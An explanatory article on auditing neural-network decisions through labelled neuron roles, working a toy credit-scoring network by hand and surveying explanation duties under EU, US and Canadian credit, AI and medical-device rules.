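# Auditing neural network decisions through the roles of individual neurons in law, medicine and safety-critical systems

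## Neurons, their roles and the case for auditing decisions through them

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a set of sensor readings, to one of several categories. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numbers come from training on examples, not from a programmer. As a result, nobody can read the reason for a particular decision off those numbers, which is a problem when the decision is a refused mortgage or a missed melanoma. One proposed remedy starts from the network's smallest working parts, its neurons. The idea is that if an analyst can describe what each neuron does, an examiner can trace a decision through the neurons, explain it to the person concerned and check that it rested on proper grounds.

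### One neuron, computed by hand

*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, builds a classifier in 74 lines of code that reads digits with over 96 percent accuracy. The code contains no rules about the shape of a 9 or any other digit, because such rules look easy to write but run into too many exceptions and special cases. Instead, the programmer supplies labeled examples of digits, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its answers.

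Most of those numbers are weights. A neuron takes several inputs, multiplies each by a weight (which sets how much that input counts, and in which direction), adds the products together and then adds a constant, the bias. A squashing function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The textbook uses the sigmoid function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A large positive total gives a result near 1 and a large negative total gives a result near 0. The curve between them is smooth because gradual training is very difficult with a hard threshold, where a tiny change to one weight can flip a neuron from 0 to 1 and disrupt the rest of the network.

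Take an invented neuron in a lender's network. It has two inputs, both scaled to run from 0 to 1: the share of the applicant's credit limit in use, with a weight of 4, and a measure of missed payments, with a weight of 2. The bias is −3. Applicant A uses 90 percent of the limit and scores 0.5 on missed payments:

z = (4 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.5) − 3 = 1.6

σ(1.6) ≈ 0.83

That result, 0.83, is the neuron's activation for applicant A. Applicant B uses 20 percent of the limit and has missed no payments, so the total is −2.2 and the activation is 0.10.

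Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Suppose the lender's network has just one more neuron, the output, which takes the activation above as its input, with a weight of −5 and a bias of 2, and the lender approves anyone whose output exceeds 0.5. Applicant A's output is 0.10, so the lender refuses the loan, while applicant B's is 0.82, so the lender approves it.

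Anyone who has the file of a network's weights can redo its arithmetic, even if there are billions of weights. But the file contains no description of what the numbers are for.

### Roles and labels

A neuron's role is what it responds to and how its response affects the decision. The invented neuron responds to heavy use of credit, more strongly if there are also missed payments, and its response pushes the output towards refusal. A label is an analyst's or a program's description of what the neuron responds to.

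A wrong label can be easy to miss because it fits the cases the analyst looked at. An analyst might look at the applicants with the highest activations, see that all of them have missed payments, and label the neuron "missed payments". That label misdescribes the neuron, because an applicant who uses the whole credit limit and has never missed a payment gets an activation of 0.73, while one with the worst possible payment record and no borrowing gets 0.27.

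The definition in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) rules this out. The paper treats a label as a readable approximation to the function from inputs to activation, so a reader should be able to predict from a good label which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. This covers only the input half of a role, not how the activation then affects the decision. The paper also extends labels to any unit, defined as a part of a network that gives a single number for each input. A unit can be one neuron, a channel in an image network, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons.

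The wider definition is needed because single neurons are often hard to label. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes early work on image networks that found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. Researchers could see how the car neuron combined signals from wheel neurons below it with other evidence. Language models had a few neurons like that, but the vast majority were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Amodei explains that overlapping the concepts lets a network express more of them than it has neurons. Researchers later found combinations of neurons that matched cleaner concepts, including over 30 million in one mid-sized commercial model, though Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The second figure matters more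 to an auditor, because the reason for a decision can lie in a concept that nobody has labelled.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, rather than merely sounding right. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour and reports which features weighed most in a given decision. Counterfactual explanations, another type, state how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook grant that both are useful, but argue that no number of such explanations provides an understanding of how the network works as a whole, or of what it will do with an input unlike any before.

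Labels given to neurons after a network is trained are post-hoc explanations, even though they refer to the network's internals. They can be just as unfaithful as other post-hoc explanations.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a network interpretable may mean any of three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

They may mean that it has a readable structure, small or orderly enough for a person to follow the arithmetic. The lender's neuron does, and some designers of credit-scoring networks restrict each hidden unit to two inputs for this reason. They may mean that someone can tell a plausible story about its decisions. Or they may mean that there is a verified account of its decisions, which somebody has tested against the network's behaviour and found consistent with it.

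A neuron can have a readable structure and still be mislabeled. The label "missed payments" was plausible but false, even though the neuron's structure was perfectly readable. That structure made the mistake easy to find, but somebody still had to look. Conversely, an experimenter can verify a claim about one unit inside a network far too large for anyone to read.

Experts also have trouble telling a plausible story from a verified explanation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies whose explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network looked credible but contradicted each other. A third study was needed to show that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. A bank or hospital that had read only one of the first two studies would have had no obvious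 sign of a problem.

### The aeroplane argument

The most confident case for neuron roles rests on a comparison with engineering. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) make it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, which introduces a tool for labelling neurons automatically. They observe that people build an aeroplane step by step from components that each serve a specific function, such as wings and wheels, which makes the whole machine easier to understand and its safety easier to validate. An optimisation process produces a neural network all at once, with no description of what any neuron is for. They call this difference a "trust gap" and hold that closing it requires people to understand and validate the individual components.

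In Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, Wojciech Samek adds a figure to the comparison. He says that an Airbus A340-600 has over four million parts, and that engineers must understand and document the function and reliability of each one so that they can check and trust the whole. Samek also co-wrote the SemanticLens paper, so the two statements amount to one argument from one research group. They argue that engineers can certify an aeroplane because each part has a known function, so a neural network could be certified too if its parts had known functions.

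Aviation practice gives the argument some support. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *14 C.F.R. § 25.1301* (2024), each item of installed equipment must suit its intended function and be labeled with its identity, function or operating limits, as applicable. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Engineers derive the requirements for a small part from those of the larger system and can trace each one back up. They can't do this with a trained network, because its lowest-level "requirements" are thousands of learned weights that nobody derived from higher-level requirements. Known neuron roles look like a way to restore this traceability.

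Kästner and Crook want knowledge of a network's parts to complement testing, since it is impossible to test every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If an apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it, CLIP would classify the picture as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing did not reveal this weakness. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to images and to written words, which makes the failure easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness.

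In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Explainable AI*, Samek responds to a different objection, that good trials are enough for people to take medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. He replies that developers judged AI models by performance scores for years, and that some high-scoring models turned out to rely on irrelevant cues. One classifier recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of the pictures shared.

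The horse case is a good argument for careful testing but a weaker one for studying neuron roles. A test set without watermarks would also have revealed the model's reliance on them, and Fraunhofer HHI uses the case to show the value of heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed to a decision but do not label neurons. CLIP is the better example because knowledge of specific neurons provided the explanation there.

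The comparison with aeroplane parts also has limits. An engineer specifies what each part must do before it is built, and a part that does something else is defective. With a neural network, an analyst has to work out what each neuron does after the network has been trained, so every stated function is a hypothesis. Kästner and Crook, who favour explaining networks through their parts, reject the engineering comparison partly for this reason. They recommend studying a complex network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into sub-functions, assigning these to parts and running experiments to test the assignment.

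The other weakness of the aeroplane argument is that documenting the parts does not show that the whole works. NASA (2024), in a presentation on machine learning in aviation, states that safety is not an intrinsic property of a machine-learning component, which may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. The FAA's performance-based rules for aircraft systems likewise require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that any failures stay within acceptable limits. An aeroplane with four million well-documented parts would not be certified unless someone had also shown that the assembled machine works. Even at its strongest, then, the aeroplane argument supports known roles only as one ingredient of certification.

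### Five conditions for an audit

Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." By this definition, a decision is auditable if an independent examiner with the same system can check the stated account of it and reach the same conclusion. To support an audit, neuron roles would have to provide an account that can be checked in this way. This is a stricter demand than openness, because a lender could publish every weight and two examiners would still have no account to agree or disagree about.

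The case for auditing decisions through neuron roles then needs five things to be true.

1. Every unit that matters to the decision has a role that someone can state.
2. The label on each of those units is true.
3. The labelled units carry the decision.
4. A second auditor would reach the same account.
5. The person owed the explanation can use it.

If any one of them fails, the audit fails, however well the others hold. The lender's network is small enough to show how.

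Suppose the network has a second hidden neuron, a polysemantic one that responds both to certain postcodes and to irregular income, and nobody manages to describe its role. Any list of reasons for a refusal would then be incomplete, and the missing reason could be unlawful.

In another case, the network keeps the single neuron and its false label. Applicant A receives a refusal letter that gives missed payments as the reason, clears the payment record entirely, stays at 90 percent of the credit limit and applies again. The network's output rises from 0.10 to 0.23, and the lender refuses again. Missed payments had some effect on the output, but clearing them all was not enough to get the loan approved.

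The corrected label, "heavy use of credit, worse with missed payments", doesn't show whether the neuron affected the decision. The usual check is ablation, which means switching the neuron off or fixing its value and seeing how the output changes. Setting the activation to 0 raises applicant A's output to 0.88 and turns the refusal into an approval. The effect is clear because the toy network contains nothing else. In a larger network, other neurons may respond to the same facts and keep the refusal in place. The neuron's weight in the output may also be close to zero, in which case even an accurate label explains nothing about the decision.

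A second auditor might consider 0 an unnatural value and instead replace the activation with its average over all applicants, say 0.45. Applicant A's output is then 0.44, which is still a refusal. The first auditor reports that the neuron decided the case and the second reports that it did not, although both followed a defensible procedure on the same network and calculated correctly. Mahale set out to measure this kind of disagreement, in which competent analysts apply the same tool to the same system with different reasonable settings.

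An explanation that all auditors agree on can still be useless to the person who receives it. Applicant A could act on learning that using 90 percent of a credit limit counts heavily against an application, but not on learning that a hidden unit output 0.83. A doctor or a safety engineer would need different information. Fraunhofer HHI lists which explanations help which users, and in which contexts, as an open question for the field.

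An auditor has good reason to test the conditions in the order given. A label can't be checked until someone has stated the neuron's role, and showing that a decision depends on the neuron is of little use if the label is false. An auditor can depart from this order by switching off an unlabeled neuron and learning that it mattered, but "an unidentified part of the system changed the outcome" is not a reason a lender could give an applicant.

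## What a person affected by an automated decision must be told

A description of a network's neurons can satisfy a legal duty only if the duty calls for that kind of description. So before examining the network, an auditor has to find out who owes an explanation, who can demand it and what it must contain. Credit is the best place to start, because US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s and the EU's highest court has now ruled twice on credit scores. None of the main rules in the EU, the US or Canada mentions neurons, but several require the explanation to be true, so knowledge of a network's internals could matter.

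### When a score counts as a decision

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most here. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

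Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to supply the same information without being asked, around the time it obtains the data.

Credit scoring seemed to fall outside both provisions, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay by placing each person in a group with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about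 her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU rejected that last argument. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It found the effects significant by relying on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. When a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision.

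Their strongest reason was that OQ would otherwise have a right to an explanation that nobody could give her. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain anything, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to, but it generally would not have the information.

Under the ruling, the duty can fall on the company that holds the model, even if that company never deals with the applicant. The judgment covers a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, so before examining the network, an auditor needs the lender's records of how often it accepted applicants with low scores. A lender whose staff regularly overrule the score could argue that the score does not play a determining role.

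Article 22 also restricts decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. A network's hidden units could be directly relevant to this restriction. For example, a unit in a lender's network might learn to track ethnic origin by combining postcodes with other inputs, and a list of the inputs would not reveal this. In the SCHUFA case, which did not concern such a unit, the judges noted that safeguards for automated decisions must include measures to prevent discriminatory effects.

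### Explaining a refused phone contract

*SCHUFA* settled who owes the explanation, and the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what it must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only one thing about its method, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

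The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to, holding that the company had already disclosed enough, although it had added nothing since losing. CK went back to court. The Vienna judges noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while in her actual profile the company had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month, so the explanation either described a different calculation or was wrong.

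They appointed an expert, whose answer amounted to letting CK redo the sum. The company should hand over:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the rest of the information was accurate.

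The CJEU instead reasoned from the purpose of the explanation: a person must understand the reasons for a decision to express a view on it and contest it. The court therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard on its own. The company also cannot avoid this duty by claiming that its system is too complicated to explain.

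Sending applicants a list of labelled neurons is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR. Even if every label were correct, a list of a thousand neurons would be much closer to a description of every step than to a concise explanation. A short summary based on those labels might comply, but it would do so because it was short and clear, and a summary produced without examining any neurons could do just as well.

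The judges said that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone who can submit inputs to a network and read its outputs can produce one. Applicant A, whom the invented lender's network refused in the previous section, used 90 percent of the credit limit and scored 0.5 on missed payments. Running the network again with other values shows that it would have approved A at just under 40 percent of the limit with the same payment record, or at just under 65 percent with no missed payments. But the judges said only that the national court "could" accept such an explanation, so a company can't treat it as a guaranteed way to comply.

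The words "actually applied" matter most for an audit. They rule out a merely plausible account of how such systems usually work, and so come close to requiring what researchers call a faithful explanation. In CK's case, the CJEU said that if her actual profile differed from the result the company had reported to her, the company had to explain how it reached the actual profile.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the duty slightly more strongly than the judgment does. According to the release, the person must be able to understand which data the company used "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment mentions only which data were used. The difference is probably small, since the judgment elsewhere requires an explanation of the procedure, but an auditor should quote the judgment because the press release isn't binding.

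The Vienna court had worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give false information without being caught. The CJEU ruled that a company which objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's solution of equipping CK to verify the calculation herself. It also held that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

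That procedure could involve technical evidence. The GDPR empowers data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work, and an authority with access to the model could have an expert test whether the company's short explanation matches what the network computes. The expert might test individual neurons, but the results would be evidence about the explanation, not the explanation itself. The judgment does not prescribe these tests or any other technical method.

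### The newer European rules

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit has given borrowers further rights. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask for human intervention and a clear and comprehensible explanation. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their views and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

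The word "involves" makes the directive broader than the GDPR. A bank that gives a loan officer a real say over each score may fall outside Article 22, but its applicants can still ask for an explanation under the directive. Each member state had to write the directive into national law by November 2025, so an auditor should also read the national version.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it calls high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up version of the Act that incorporates the changes made by Regulation 2026/1744. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a credit-scoring network it developed to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank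 is the deployer.

Under Article 86, an applicant adversely affected by a decision that the bank based on the system's output can obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a borrower will often have to turn to the GDPR or the credit directive first.

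Article 13 is meant to give the bank the understanding it needs to explain a decision. The provider must design the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks, and intended purpose. "Where applicable", these instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could reasonably read "where applicable" to mean that it must document whatever explanation tools exist but need not build any particular one. Article 14 similarly requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available.

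Regulators get much more information. Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation that lets authorities and certification bodies assess whether the system complies, and must keep it for ten years. Point 2 of Annex IV, which lists the required contents, calls in its 2024 version for the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the architecture, the data requirements and the validation tests. It also requires the provider to document what the system is designed to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters".

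That last phrase is the closest any of these European rules comes to the inside of a network, because engineers call a network's weights its parameters. But it appears among the design specifications, next to the system's objective, and legislators are unlikely to have expected a provider to state the relevance of each of several million weights. It more naturally means that the provider should explain which factors matter in the design. A provider could include labelled neurons if they helped to show the system's logic, but nothing in the list requires them. The 2026 amendments let small mid-cap enterprises use the simplified form of documentation previously meant for smaller firms.

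Most of this is not yet in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many high-risk duties were due to begin. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for credit assessment and employment. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A bank that buys a scoring network today therefore has no legal right yet to the Article 13 instructions, though it can require them in the contract.

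Other parts of the Act already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's note, lists the bans on certain AI practices and the duties on makers of general-purpose models, which the amendment did not suspend. General transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system, have mostly applied since 2 August 2026. Two additional bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but none of these provisions entitles a rejected borrower to reasons for the decision.

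The date for Article 86 is less certain. The article is in the Act's section on remedies, apart from the duties on providers and deployers, and Steptoe notes that any duty the amendment did not address keeps its old date. On that reading, the right has existed since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the duties that would give deployers the information to explain those systems do not start until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the date, it is safer for deployers to answer requests now and for auditors not to rely on Article 86 alone.

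### Reasons for refusal under US law

US law gives rejected borrowers a narrower right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that vague reasons are insufficient. A lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

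The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, explains the requirements in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if it looks irrelevant. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so in the notice, whether or not the applicant can see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

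However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the agency considers more than four unlikely to help. Applicant A's notice could therefore read only "proportion of credit limit in use; payment record", without the 40 percent threshold that an EU court might expect.

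The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to calculate the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The choice of average can change which reasons the notice lists, as an invented scorecard shows.

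| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Payment record | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 25 | 22 |

Compared with applicants at or just above the pass mark, the refused applicant falls short by 20 points on use of credit, 5 on payment record and 10 on length of residence. A lender that lists two reasons would name use of credit and length of residence. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15, 20 and 7 points, and the lender would instead name payment record and use of credit. Both notices comply, although they give different reasons for the same refusal. An auditor can't call one of them false merely because the other method gives a different answer.

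Both methods depend on each factor having its own points, which is true of a traditional scorecard but not of most neural networks. In the invented lender's network, clearing applicant A's missed payments raises the output from 0.10 to 0.23. If A had been using 50 percent of the limit, the same change would have raised it from 0.38 to 0.66 and turned a refusal into an approval. So "missed payments" has no single number of points to compare with an average. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but when a network has no points for each factor, it isn't obvious what the results should be similar to.

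The CFPB gave more specific guidance on this problem in two circulars, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders had to give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the real ones.

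The agency withdrew only its explanation of the law. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, and none of them exempts complex models. The sample forms also remain. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, includes a sample notice with a section for the principal reasons and provides that "proper use" of the forms satisfies the rule. Since the withdrawal, lenders have had more room to argue about what counts as proper use, but a lender would still have trouble defending ticking a box for a factor its system never scored.

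An auditor who finds that a lender chose the closest reason on a checklist can therefore still challenge the notice, but must base the challenge on the commentary. Neuron labels might help identify the true reasons if a network has combined its inputs in unexpected ways. But the notice must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and it is unclear whether a hidden unit's label, such as "unstable finances", would count as a specific factor or as the kind of vague phrase that the rule forbids.

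### Secret scores used by public bodies

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process can apply when a government body uses a score, but not when a private lender does. Two well-known cases reached different outcomes, though neither involved a neural network.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed a prison sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The tool's maker kept the weighting of the factors secret. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the tool worked. The court ruled against him because he had seen the report and could check the answers and criminal record used to produce it, and because the score had not determined the sentence. But it required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method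 was proprietary, that the scores described groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classified minority offenders.

Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017) concerned teachers whose jobs could depend on a score calculated from their pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores with software it treated as a trade secret. The federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. A data-entry mistake or a bug in the code could make a score wrong, and nobody outside the company could find out. But the judge did not think the teachers were entitled to the secret software. If the secrecy made the process unfair, the remedy was to stop using the scores in that way. The district later agreed in a settlement not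 to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that could not be independently verified.

The two courts disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check his inputs, partly because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The Houston court required that teachers be able to check the calculation itself. Access to the code and data would meet that requirement by letting them reproduce the score, without anyone labelling any part of the model. Labels would become relevant only if a teacher wanted to argue that a correctly calculated score measured the wrong thing.

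### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors use explanations of a model to check whether the bank understands it well enough to avoid losing money or breaking the law. The applicant may never see these explanations.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current US guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced a document in use since 2011. It mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but they include other AI models, so a neural network that only scores loan applications is covered.

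A bank should have the model examined by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. Among other things, they should judge its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions make sense. A theoretical examination will suit some models, but the Federal Reserve suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Neuron labels could be one such measure, but comparing the model with a simpler one is equally acceptable. Whichever method it uses, the bank should also compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did.

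The guidance is also not enforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinded that agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI, so the position may change again.

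Many banks buy their models, and a seller may refuse to reveal the code or the method. US supervisors still expect the bank to understand a purchased model's design and soundness and to monitor its performance. As in SCHUFA, the institution that must answer for a decision may be unable to look inside the model. A bank that wants neuron-level evidence would have to negotiate for access before signing the contract.

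Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), is more explicit about explanation. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. OSFI wrote in a letter on the final version that institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability and that it had added some at each stage of a model's life.

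The owner of an AI model should consider, before it is built, how much explanation the use requires and whether a "black box" needs other controls. The developers then set explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers assess "the level of explainability for the model workings" in light of the intended use. When the model goes live, the institution should pass explanatory outputs to the people who need them.

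OSFI's phrase "model workings" comes closer to referring to neurons than anything in the US guidance, but OSFI names no technique and sets no minimum. It also lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if the institution has other safeguards or can justify the use. A reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence about internal units in a high-risk network but accept a simpler, well-tested explanation for a low-risk one.

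### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | Required content | Anything about internal units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The controller, which can be a scoring agency, to the person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form | No. A formula or a list of every step is not enough |
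| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8) | The creditor, to the consumer | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | The provider, to the deployer | Instructions for use, including accuracy, risks and information for interpreting the output | No. Explanation features need describing "where applicable" |
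| AI Act, Article 86 (start date open to argument) | The deployer, to the person affected | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV, point 2 (from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring) | The provider, to authorities and certification bodies | General logic, design choices, architecture, relevance of parameters, data and tests | Not expressly. "Parameters" could be read to include weights, but probably doesn't mean each one |
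| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The specific and accurate principal reasons, without how or why they counted | No |
| US due process, as applied in Loomis and Houston | The public body, to the defendant or employee | Loomis: the inputs and warnings about the score. Houston: a meaningful way to check the score | No |
| US model risk guidance (not enforceable) | The bank, to its own reviewers and supervisors | Evidence of sound design, tests against outcomes and continued monitoring | No. Interpretability measures are one option |
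| OSFI Guideline E-23 (from 1 May 2027) | The institution, to its own reviewers, other stakeholders and OSFI | A level of explainability suited to the model's use and risk | No. Reviewers assess "model workings" by a method of their choice |

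## What regulators of medical devices, aircraft and vehicles ask for

Doctors and regulators can handle more technical detail than a refused borrower, so they seem a better audience for an account of a network's neurons. The borrower receives an explanation after the decision and can use it to challenge the result. A doctor needs one while deciding whether to act on a system's output, and a regulator needs evidence before any doctor uses the system. Regulators ask how a system works, but they give more weight to evidence that it works for the people and conditions it is meant for.

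### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the US, an explanation can help decide whether medical software counts as a regulated device at all. Congress created an exemption in December 2016 for some software that advises health professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document. The software must meet four criteria:

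1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily exchange, such as symptoms, a blood pressure result or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

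Criterion 1 excludes any network that reads scans or skin photographs from the exemption, so the network is a device even if its maker labels every neuron correctly. The exemption matters only for networks that work from facts in the patient's record, and even then a small change in what the software predicts can change how the FDA treats it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and will enforce the rules.

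For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software. The account should describe the software's general method, the data it relies on and its performance in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

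The FDA adds that doctors will find it easier to understand a recommendation if they can see how the logic applied to their patient. This is where neuron labels could be most useful, but only in a narrow range of cases. The FDA wants recommendations to be based on information whose meaning the doctor could independently understand, and its examples include matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. Suppose a hidden unit combines six laboratory results in a way that appears in no guideline, and an analyst labels it "early kidney stress". The doctor would have nothing in the patient's chart to check that label against.

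The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption. It considers that such software fails Criterion 4 because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency cites automation bias as well, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. An article in the National Law Review points out that many health care settings could count as time-critical, so developers still run a considerable risk of having their software classed as a device.

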